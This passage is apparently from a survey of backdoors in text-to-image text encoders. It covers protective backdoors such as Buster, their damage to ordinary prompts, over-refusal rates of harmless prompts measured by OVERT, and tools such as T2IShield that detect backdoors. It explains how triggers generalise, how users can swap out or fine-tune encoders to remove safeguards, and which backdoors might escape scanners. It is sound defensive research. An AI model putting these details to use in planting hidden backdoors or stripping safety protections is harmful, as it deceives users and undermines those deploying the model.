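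*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) compares a prompt's embedding with groups of harmful and harmless prompts, so it also responds to meaning instead of particular words. It then finds the part of the picture most closely linked to the harmful concept and edits only that part. If it flags a harmless prompt by mistake, the user still gets most of the requested picture, whereas Buster may replace the whole picture with a cat.

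## Effects on ordinary prompts

A backdoor in the text encoder can spoil the results of prompts that do not contain its trigger. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, from February 2026, shows this with one of Struppek and colleagues' single-word backdoors. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder so that a trigger character would give a picture the style of a black-and-white photo. When they asked for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, the picture was black and white with the original encoder but in colour with the altered one.

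The encoder had learned to produce the style in response to a hidden trigger, but had become worse at producing it when a prompt asked for it. Prompts asking for similar styles in pictures of a woman reading a book also gave poor results, and some of the pictures looked like cartoons.

The utility loss should prevent such changes. But it covers only the captions used in training, and presumably few of those ask for black-and-white photos.

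### Why the damage collects around the target

The researchers' explanation starts from the drift of a prompt $x$, the difference between its embeddings in the backdoored and the clean encoder:

$$\Delta f(x) = f_{\text{bd}}(x) - f_{\text{clean}}(x)$$

During training, the backdoor loss pulls all kinds of triggered prompts towards the target, while the utility loss holds ordinary prompts in place. The researchers argue that the target itself therefore hardly moves, but the embeddings around it have to shift to accommodate the new arrivals. For a prompt $x$ that means nearly the same as the target $x_0$, the drift is then roughly

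$$\Delta f(x) \approx J\,(x - x_0) + \Delta f(x_0)$$

The term $x - x_0$ stands for a small difference in meaning, such as the one between "grayscale photo" and "black and white photo". The Jacobian $J$ gives the rate at which each number in the drift changes as the prompt moves in each direction. If all these rates are near zero, prompts close to the target drift as little as the target does, but if some are large, a prompt that differs only slightly from the target can drift a long way.

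The researchers call the backdoor a low-rank deformation centred on the target, which means that nearby prompts drift mainly along a few shared directions. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one that separates photographic styles and one that separates subjects. Suppose also that the target does not drift, and that the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A prompt that differs from the target by 0.5 in style and 0.3 in subject then drifts 0.4 closer in style, which leaves it only 0.1 away in style but still 0.3 away in subject. The encoder's outputs for a cat and a woman remain distinct, but its outputs for several styles are nearly the same, so the U-Net can no longer distinguish the requested style from the others. The distortion spreads to related prompts because "grayscale", "monochrome" and "black and white" all depend on the same direction.

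Text changes in discrete steps, so the researchers estimated the slopes by swapping words. They divided the change in drift between two neighbouring prompts by the distance between the prompts' clean embeddings. In the example, this ratio is 0.4 / 0.58, or about 0.69. They also measured the share of the variation in drift that lay along its two strongest directions. Both the ratio and this share were higher around black-and-white prompts than around neutral ones.

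This supports the low-rank explanation for styles, although the researchers did not test whether undoing the distortion would restore the pictures. When the target was a dog instead of a style, the drift spread over more directions, so the explanation fits objects less well.

### The SEMAD test

The researchers propose a test for such damage called SEMAD, short for Semantic Alignment and Drift. One part compares a prompt's embeddings in the two encoders:

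$$\text{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x), f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

A semantic drift score (SDS) of 0 means that the embedding still points in the same direction. The other part of the evaluation measures the change in CLIP score between pictures generated with each encoder from the same random numbers.

To test the black-and-white backdoor, the researchers made 120 related prompts by combining 20 subjects, such as "a woman" and "a robot", with six phrases for the style, such as "monochrome photo". Another 120 prompts paired the same subjects with neutral phrases, such as "studio photo". None of the prompts contained the trigger.

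On average, related prompts drifted 9.43 times as much as neutral ones. The ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor whose target was a blurry photo and 1.50 for one whose target was a dog.

The pictures also changed. CLIP scores for some black-and-white prompts fell severely, by as much as 0.10, or about a third of a typical score, while scores for neutral prompts hardly changed. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (t = −3.61). If each prompt contributed one score, the average effect was moderate, at slightly under half a standard deviation.

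For the dog backdoor, dog prompts and unrelated prompts did not differ significantly (p = 0.83). The researchers still report damage among the worst-affected dog prompts. At the fifth percentile, the score fell by 0.0261 for dog prompts and 0.0229 for unrelated ones. But at the first percentile, unrelated prompts did slightly worse, so the evidence for damage specific to dog prompts is weak.

Two other attacks gave results similar to those for the styles:

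- Nightshade trains an image generator on mislabelled pictures. The researchers used 100 pet photographs to link prompts about dogs with cats, and ordinary prompts about cats then matched their pictures less well.
- Noisy Alignment plants a backdoor in an image classifier's encoder. The target was the lorikeet, a kind of parrot, and other birds drifted slightly more than lorikeets did. This fits the idea that the target stays in place while its neighbours move.

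A backdoor planted by textual inversion, which trains only the vector for one made-up word, caused almost no damage to prompts without the trigger.

Retraining an encoder can cause some damage even without a backdoor. The researchers retrained a clean encoder for reference, but they tested it on general prompts instead of black-and-white ones, so some of the drift they attribute to the backdoor may come from retraining.

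Yousaf and colleagues measured CLIP's average accuracy on 11 sets of photographs. It was 74.3% for the original model, 67.3% after retraining on safe data without redirection, and 52.2% for Safe-CLIP. Retraining alone thus accounted for about seven of the 22 points that Safe-CLIP lost.

### How an average hides the damage

Struppek and colleagues had found almost no loss of quality with the same kind of backdoor. The two findings are compatible because a general test contains few prompts close to any one target.

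A backdoor can make a model much worse at one kind of ordinary prompt while barely changing its average CLIP score. Suppose ten of the 1,000 captions in a test ask for black-and-white photos, and the backdoor lowers the scores of those ten from 0.30 to 0.20 but leaves the others at 0.30. The average falls only from 0.300 to 0.299, which looks like noise.

The FID is even less sensitive, because its first term squares the change in the average embedding. If 1% of the pictures change, the average moves 1% as far as it would if all of them changed in the same way, so the squared term is one ten-thousandth as large. A colour photo of a cat is also realistic, so the wrong style wouldn't count as a mistake in the FID.

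ImageNet accuracy showed damage in Buster that did not appear in the FID. It would probably not show that an encoder had lost the meaning of "grayscale", because no ImageNet class is a photographic style.

Tests of concept erasure have a similar gap. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that most benchmarks mainly measure how thoroughly a method erases a concept and give little information about similar concepts that should survive. A better report would score prompts near the target separately and include the worst 5% or 10% of results.

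### Words close to the trigger

A backdoor can also affect prompts that only resemble its trigger. In *PEPPER*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied a backdoor that made a model draw a zebra in response to "beautiful cat". The model still drew a zebra when they typed "pretty neko", using the Japanese word for cat. With another trigger, "mb pen", the attack succeeded every time, even after a program had replaced words in the prompt with synonyms.

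A protective backdoor can respond to phrases close to its trigger. This helps it catch synonyms that its developer did not list, but harmless phrases may also activate it.

Both examples come from EvilEdit, an attack that changes the U-Net, so they are only indirect evidence about text encoders. EvilEdit worked every time on short prompts such as "a photo of beautiful cat", but at most 5% of the time when the trigger was in a longer caption. Chew and colleagues suggest that a trigger has less influence when the U-Net's attention is divided among many other words.

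Research on concept erasure also shows that removing one concept can affect similar ones. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects, such as "a small red wooden car". The original model drew the concepts that were meant to survive erasure about 92% of the time. After erasure, it drew them 53% to 68% of the time. The concepts closest to the erased one were affected most; erasing "red car", for example, also affected red buses.

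AdvUnlearn, one of the six methods, retrains the text encoder, as Buster does. It preserved about 55% to 57% of the concepts, roughly as many as most of the methods that change the U-Net.

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, found the same problem with artists. After they erased one artist's style, accuracy on similar artists fell from 69.0% to between 22.8% and 61.0%, depending on the method, with AdvUnlearn at 27.4%. Where a method needed a substitute for the erased concept, they used an empty prompt. Bui and colleagues found that this choice was especially damaging to related concepts, so a better substitute might have reduced some of these losses.

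*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that limiting the change to the part of the picture where the concept appears doesn't fully prevent damage to related concepts. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) attributes this damage to methods that remove the features a concept shares with related concepts along with its distinctive ones. When their method calculates what to remove, it takes into account a small set of concepts to keep.

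### Medical, artistic and educational prompts

For a safeguard against nudity or violence, harmless subjects close in meaning to the trigger include surgery, classical sculpture and war memorials. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, measured how close such subjects are to unsafe ones in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained a simple classifier to separate the embeddings of unsafe terms from those of unrelated harmless ones, such as "river" and "bread".

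The classifier recognised 94.5% of unsafe terms that it had not seen in training. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of general harmless terms, but 27.0% of harmless terms from areas such as medical emergencies, combat sports and historical conflict. The terms tested in these areas included "wound care", "boxing" and "museum exhibit".

The experiment used embeddings, not images, so the 27.0% figure does not estimate how many such prompts a safeguard would spoil. But the classifier's task resembles Buster's training with the paired prompts left out. In both cases, most of the harmless examples are far from the harmful ones, so the boundary between them can fall in the wrong place.

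A safeguard that covers seven categories of unsafe content might disturb many more ordinary prompts than one that covers only nudity. Park and colleagues estimated that the terms in one unsafe category vary along about 22 directions, while the terms from all seven together vary along about 187. When they removed more of these directions from every embedding, harmless terms close to the unsafe ones lost more of their original meaning.

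In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the best counts of legitimate requests that fail. They wrote harmless prompts that sound dangerous and submitted them to image generators current in 2025. For example, FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL-E 3 both refused a prompt for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. The table gives the percentage of prompts each system refused. The last two rows are averages over nine categories.

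| Prompts | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, programming interface | DALL-E 3, website | FLUX1.1-Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, related to sex | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
| Harmless, related to violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmless, related to self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| Harmless, all categories | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 2.0 |
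| Harmful, all categories | 48.6 | 57.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 | 3.0 |

Systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. The refusal rates overstate how often ordinary users would be refused, because Cheng and colleagues kept only harmless prompts that another model tended to reject. When they had a language model reword these prompts, refusals fell, but the new wording kept the original meaning in only 66.2% of prompts related to sex and 44.0% of those related to illegal activities.

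Text-to-image systems mostly rely on filters, and users can see when a filter refuses a prompt. A user who asks for a diagram of a breast examination and gets a cat will also notice the error. But partial redirection might produce a plausible diagram with missing or incorrect anatomy, which a student might not notice. No study appears to have counted how often protective backdoors redirect medical, artistic or educational prompts.

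### Would a protective backdoor do the same damage?

*When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* and *PEPPER* tested hostile backdoors, so their results do not directly measure the harm from protective ones. The encoder is trained the same way for either purpose, but protective backdoors use different triggers and targets, and some add safeguards for ordinary prompts.

Word erasure in *Rickrolling the Artist* is the closest match to the black-and-white backdoor because both use the same two losses and the same kind of single-word replacement. Since the erasure triggers are everyday words, they may affect more harmless phrases than an unusual character used as a trigger.

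Buster also retrains the encoder with these losses, but its target is an object. The weak result for the dog backdoor suggests that Buster might do little damage to prompts about cats. The Nightshade result suggests more damage, but that attack trains on mislabelled pictures, so it resembles Buster less than the dog backdoor does. The risk is probably greater for prompts similar to Buster's trigger, which covers a wide range of meanings.

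Buster's paired prompts address this risk by including harmless prompts near the trigger in the utility loss. An experiment by Amara and colleagues suggests that such examples help only partly. When they erased "cat" and set the method to preserve tigers and panthers, pictures of similar animals improved but remained worse than the original model's. As they added more similar animals to the preserved set, cats began to reappear. Preserving unrelated things, such as houses and boats, did not prevent the distortions. Buster's pairs also don't protect prompts near the target, because none of the published examples is about cats.

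The weight penalty that Hintersdorf and colleagues used for names limits how far the encoder's weights can move, but even a small change could still mostly affect a few related prompts. They tested closely related prompts, using the names of other celebrities, and found a loss of only about one percentage point.

THEMIS differs most from the tested attacks. It leaves the text encoder unchanged, so any damage is limited to prompts that use the shared subject.

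SEMAD could show whether the damage carries over to Buster. A researcher would need three groups of about 120 prompts:

- prompts near the target, such as "a studio photo of a Siamese kitten"
- harmless prompts near the trigger, such as "a marble nude in a museum" or "a nurse changing a wound dressing"
- neutral prompts about unrelated subjects.

The researcher would compare the original encoder with Buster and with a copy retrained on the utility loss alone. This comparison requires no image generation. If Buster shifted prompts near the target or trigger much more than the copy did, while neutral prompts stayed in place, the backdoor would be the likely cause. People could then look at images generated from the same prompts and count those that had turned into cats or lost something the user asked for. Training Buster again without the paired prompts, and once more with a weight penalty,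 would show how much each protects ordinary prompts.

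## Public weights, newer models and who can undo the change

How well a protective backdoor works depends on what the person running the model can change. Zhao and colleagues designed Buster for a developer who trains a complete image generator and uploads it for anyone to download. They assume hostile users can remove filters and type any prompt, but can't train or fine-tune a model.

Wu and colleagues assume that THEMIS users have more freedom, because they already have an unmodified image generator and control every step of generation. Only the small embedding file for one subject carries a backdoor, and users can't make a replacement.

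### What the user can replace

The THEMIS assumption suits shared files because the user has no other source for what the file contains. Unsafe image generators are freely available, but they can't draw the subject without the file. The publisher only has to keep unprotected versions of the file out of circulation.

An embedding works only with certain versions of an image generator, so the publisher also knows which generator people will use. But when the base model becomes obsolete, the protected file does too, and the publisher has to train a new embedding.

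An altered text encoder is easier to replace, because an ordinary encoder does the same job and performs slightly better on harmless prompts. If the original encoder is public and fits the same model, the backdoor restrains only people who don't know about it or don't want to remove it. This is true of early Stable Diffusion. The Buster paper uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 with OpenAI's public CLIP encoder as one baseline, and this combination behaves like any undefended model. Zhao and colleagues list as an advantage that a developer can attach Buster's encoder to a different image generator without retraining, but the same compatibility lets a user replace Buster's encoder with another one.

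A developer could avoid this problem by training a new encoder and releasing only a backdoored version. Zhao and colleagues describe a defender who could do this, since they control the whole training process, but the paper tests Buster on encoders that were already public without the backdoor.

The assumption that users can't fine-tune a model is also doubtful. Buster's training took less than a minute on one data-centre processor, so changing an encoder of this size takes little computing power. Developers of open models now expect their users to fine-tune. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announces a 5.6-billion-parameter model with a base version meant for fine-tuning. Hawkins and colleagues found thousands of LoRA adapters, which shows that many people already do this kind of training. Users can also run a strong model without a data centre. Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.1 works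 on older consumer graphics cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*.

An encoder backdoor in a downloadable model is therefore most useful for people who don't want harmful pictures. Someone who types "Japanese body" and expects a clothed person has no reason to undo the change. The backdoor offers much less protection against determined users, the group Zhao and colleagues mainly had in mind.

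### Hosted services

Many people use hosted image generators, which return a picture for a prompt but give users no access to the weights or filters. OpenAI's hosted models hold the first three places in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*. Wu and colleagues note that most methods for controlling image generators were designed for hosted services, where the publisher controls both training and deployment.

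Users can't delete the filters here, so the main argument for a protective backdoor doesn't apply, but a backdoor could still catch some of the harmful requests that the filters miss. Suppose the filters miss 5% of harmful requests and the backdoor fails on 10%. If the two failures were unrelated, only 0.5% of harmful requests would get through. In practice the share would probably be higher, because an unusually worded prompt may get past both.

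This extra protection would make the model handle ordinary prompts somewhat worse, and it would make mistakes harder to correct. A company can change a filter's threshold immediately, but to fix a faulty backdoor it has to retrain the encoder and test it again.

Zhao and colleagues prefer a picture of a cat to a rejection message because the redirection still works after someone has downloaded the model and disabled its checks. Users of a hosted service can't disable its checks, so the service could keep the original encoder for making pictures and run Buster's encoder alongside it as a detector. If Buster's encoder gave a prompt an embedding close to that of the cat prompt, the service would refuse the request. Harmless prompts would keep their original embeddings, so false alarms would be the only effect on people who write them.

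Used this way, Buster would be a prompt filter. The published experiments don't show whether it would be a good one, because none of the nine baselines they compare it with filters prompts.

Hosted services can also use a trigger that the user never types. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), a benchmark for beneficial backdoors in language models, includes a safety trigger that the operator places in the system prompt. These are the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The model refuses harmful requests when the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise. This works only if the operator controls the system prompt, so anyone running a downloaded copy could leave the trigger out.

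### Buster on other versions of Stable Diffusion

Most of Buster's results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but Zhao and colleagues also tested it on versions 2.0 and XL. They altered only the first of XL's two text encoders. They probably used the sexual prompts from I2P for these tests, because the similarity scores for version 1.4 nearly match the earlier scores for that set.

| Model | Removal rate (NudeNet) | Harmful prompts: similarity to target | Harmful prompts: similarity to original embedding | Ordinary prompts: similarity to original embedding |
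|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 92.47% | 0.776 | 0.451 | 0.933 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 97.31% | 0.868 | 0.683 | 0.975 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, one of two encoders | 88.71% | 0.786 | 0.449 | 0.923 |

Buster's removal rates for the three models are not directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues define the rate relative to the number of flagged pictures from undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4. They apparently used that number for all three models, because the rates correspond exactly to 172, 181 and 165 pictures out of 186. The rate for version 2.0, the highest of the three, therefore includes any reduction that would occur without Buster.

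That reduction may be large. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a close relative with filtered training data, scored 65.4% in the main comparison without any backdoor. If version 2.0 scored the same, it would produce about 64 flagged pictures without Buster. The drop to five with Buster would then be a reduction of about 92%, the same as on version 1.4.

The similarities are also hard to compare between the two versions. Harmful prompts ended up closer to the target on version 2.0 than on version 1.4, but they also stayed closer to their original embeddings. This may be because version 2.0's encoder gives all prompts more similar embeddings to begin with.

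Buster works surprisingly well on Stable Diffusion XL, given that the second encoder still passes the original request to the image generator. With Buster, the model produced 21 flagged pictures, compared with 14 for version 1.4, a difference that could be due to chance. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion 3, altering only some of the encoders was much less effective at replacing a whole prompt. But they counted a success only if the target appeared, whereas Buster's removal rate is based only on whether the nudity disappears. A confused mixture of a cat and the original request may therefore count as a removal. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many flagged pictures undefended Stable Diffusion XL produces, or what happens when both encoders are altered.

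### Text encoders after CLIP

Newer image generators rely less on CLIP, and some don't have a separate text encoder at all. Chen and colleagues list the encoders of several models released up to 2025. The University of Virginia's *image generation guide* reports that FLUX.2 replaced CLIP with the language model Mistral Small. Tencent's HunyuanImage-3.0 uses one large transformer for text and images, according to *HunyuanImage-3.0 uses reinforcement learning and thinking tokens to better understand prompts*. According to The AI Bench, a website that ranks models, HiDream-O1-Image, released in May 2026, has no separate text encoder.

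| Model | How it reads the prompt |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One CLIP encoder |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Two CLIP encoders |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL |
| FLUX.1 | Two encoders, including T5-XXL |
| HiDream-I1 | Four encoders, including large language models |
| FLUX.2 | Mistral Small |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | One model for text and images |
| HiDream-O1-Image | No separate text encoder |

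In principle, Buster's training doesn't depend on CLIP, because the teacher and student can be copies of any network that turns a prompt into embeddings. But training the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 would need far more memory and probably much more time. The three encoders have 5.6 billion parameters together, about 85% of them in T5-XXL, while the CLIP encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion has about 123 million.

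Some of the tests would also have to change. The ImageNet test works because CLIP's text encoder has a matching image encoder, and a language model such as Mistral Small has none. Researchers would need to generate and compare more pictures to find out whether ordinary prompts produce worse images.

A language model might also make a better semantic trigger. It has learned from much more text than CLIP and may be better at telling "wearing clothes" from "wearing no clothes". A student trained from it would then need fewer paired prompts. No published experiment appears to test this.

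Developers of image generators often use a text encoder that someone else has already released, as Stable Diffusion's developers did with CLIP. This is also true of language models used as encoders, since T5-XXL and Mistral Small can be downloaded separately. If one of them had a backdoor planted in it, a user could replace it with the public original as easily as with CLIP.

If a model has no separate text encoder, users can't remove the backdoor by replacing the encoder, so it would be harder to undo. But the developer would have to train the backdoor into the network that generates the images, and could no longer train on text alone. The method would then resemble concept ablation more than Buster. In a model like HunyuanImage-3.0, which also produces text, the developer would have to check that the change hadn't damaged its written answers.

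Some evidence suggests that encoder backdoors work on newer designs, but it comes from research on attacks. Chen and colleagues worked on Stable Diffusion 3, and they mention an earlier study that altered one of FLUX's two encoders so that the model produced cats instead of dogs. No one appears to have published a test of a protective backdoor on FLUX.2, HunyuanImage-3.0 or HiDream-O1-Image.

### Tools that look for hostile backdoors

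A company that downloads a model from a stranger may want to check it for hostile backdoors. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that examines the U-Net's cross-attention while the model generates a picture. For each token, the tool records an attention map, which shows the parts of the picture that the token influences. In an ordinary prompt about a dog on a sofa, the maps for "dog" and "sofa" differ. When a trigger replaces the whole picture, it suppresses the other words and their maps become similar.

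The simpler of the tool's two tests measures how much the maps differ from their average:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert M^{(i)} - \bar{M} \rVert_F$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $M^{(i)}$ is the map for token $i$ and $\bar{M}$ is the average map. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences. If $F$ is below 2.5, the tool flags the prompt. On backdoors from *Rickrolling the Artist*, it caught 97.8% of triggered prompts, and 92.5% of the prompts it flagged contained a trigger.

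This test works poorly when the trigger changes only part of the picture. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, developed NaviT2I for such cases. It hides one meaningful word of the prompt at a time and measures the effect on the image generator's first step:

$$V_k = \frac{\delta(c, c_k)}{D(c, c_k)}$$

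The numerator is the change in the network's activations when word $k$ is hidden, and the denominator is the change in the prompt's embedding. A word is suspicious if hiding it changes the activations far more, relative to the change in the embedding, than expected. NaviT2I flags the prompt if the highest value is unusually large relative to the average of the lower ones.

Zhai and colleagues measured the tools by AUROC, the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen triggered prompt a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing.

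| Tool | Backdoor that replaces the whole prompt | Backdoor that changes one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, simpler test | 95.4% | 50.3% |
| T2IShield, second test | 94.1% | 80.2% |
| NaviT2I | 99.9% | 99.8% |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, NaviT2I scored 99.9% and 82.8%. T2IShield could not run on that model because it needs the U-Net's attention maps.

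Neither group tested a protective backdoor, but the tools don't distinguish backdoors by purpose. T2IShield should detect Buster fairly easily, because Buster redirects every harmful prompt to the same cat. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes an attack that, like Buster, is triggered by a prompt's meaning. When the attack's target was a single thing, T2IShield detected 98% to 100% of triggered prompts and NaviT2I detected 34%. NaviT2I probably does worse because it looks for one influential word, and a meaning can be spread over several. Word erasure might escape both tools, since a word that the encoder ignores has little effect on image generation.

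If a scanner flags a prompt because of a protective backdoor, blocking it does no immediate harm, because the prompt would have produced a picture of a cat anyway. The bigger risk is that the company may then conclude that the model is dangerous and reject it, or replace the encoder and so remove the protection.

T2IShield also has a repair step, which finds the trigger word and makes the model treat it like an empty prompt. In tests on hostile backdoors, the best version lowered their success rate from 97% to 1%. The same step could stop a protective backdoor from redirecting prompts to its target, but it would not necessarily bring the unwanted content back. If the trigger is the word "naked", treating it as empty has much the same effect as word erasure. With Buster, the repair might find no single word to change.

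A publisher has good reason to disclose a protective backdoor. *Backdoor4Good* notes that most research treats backdoors only as threats, so a company that finds an undisclosed one is likely to assume it is malicious. The publisher could describe the kinds of prompt that activate the backdoor, the target it redirects them to, and the measured effect on ordinary prompts. The company could then attribute a scanner's alert on a request for nudity to the disclosed backdoor, and investigate an alert on a prompt about a kitchen.

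Disclosing the backdoor does little harm, although hostile users learn which part of the model to replace. If the backdoor erases people's names, the publisher can disclose that it exists without listing the people it protects.

A model with a disclosed backdoor may also contain a hidden one, and a dishonest publisher could blame a scanner's warnings on the disclosed one. Adding a safeguard later may not help. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) found in *Erased but Not Forgotten* that a hostile backdoor can survive later concept erasure. A company that plans to add its own protective backdoor should therefore start from a copy of the model whose origin it can verify.
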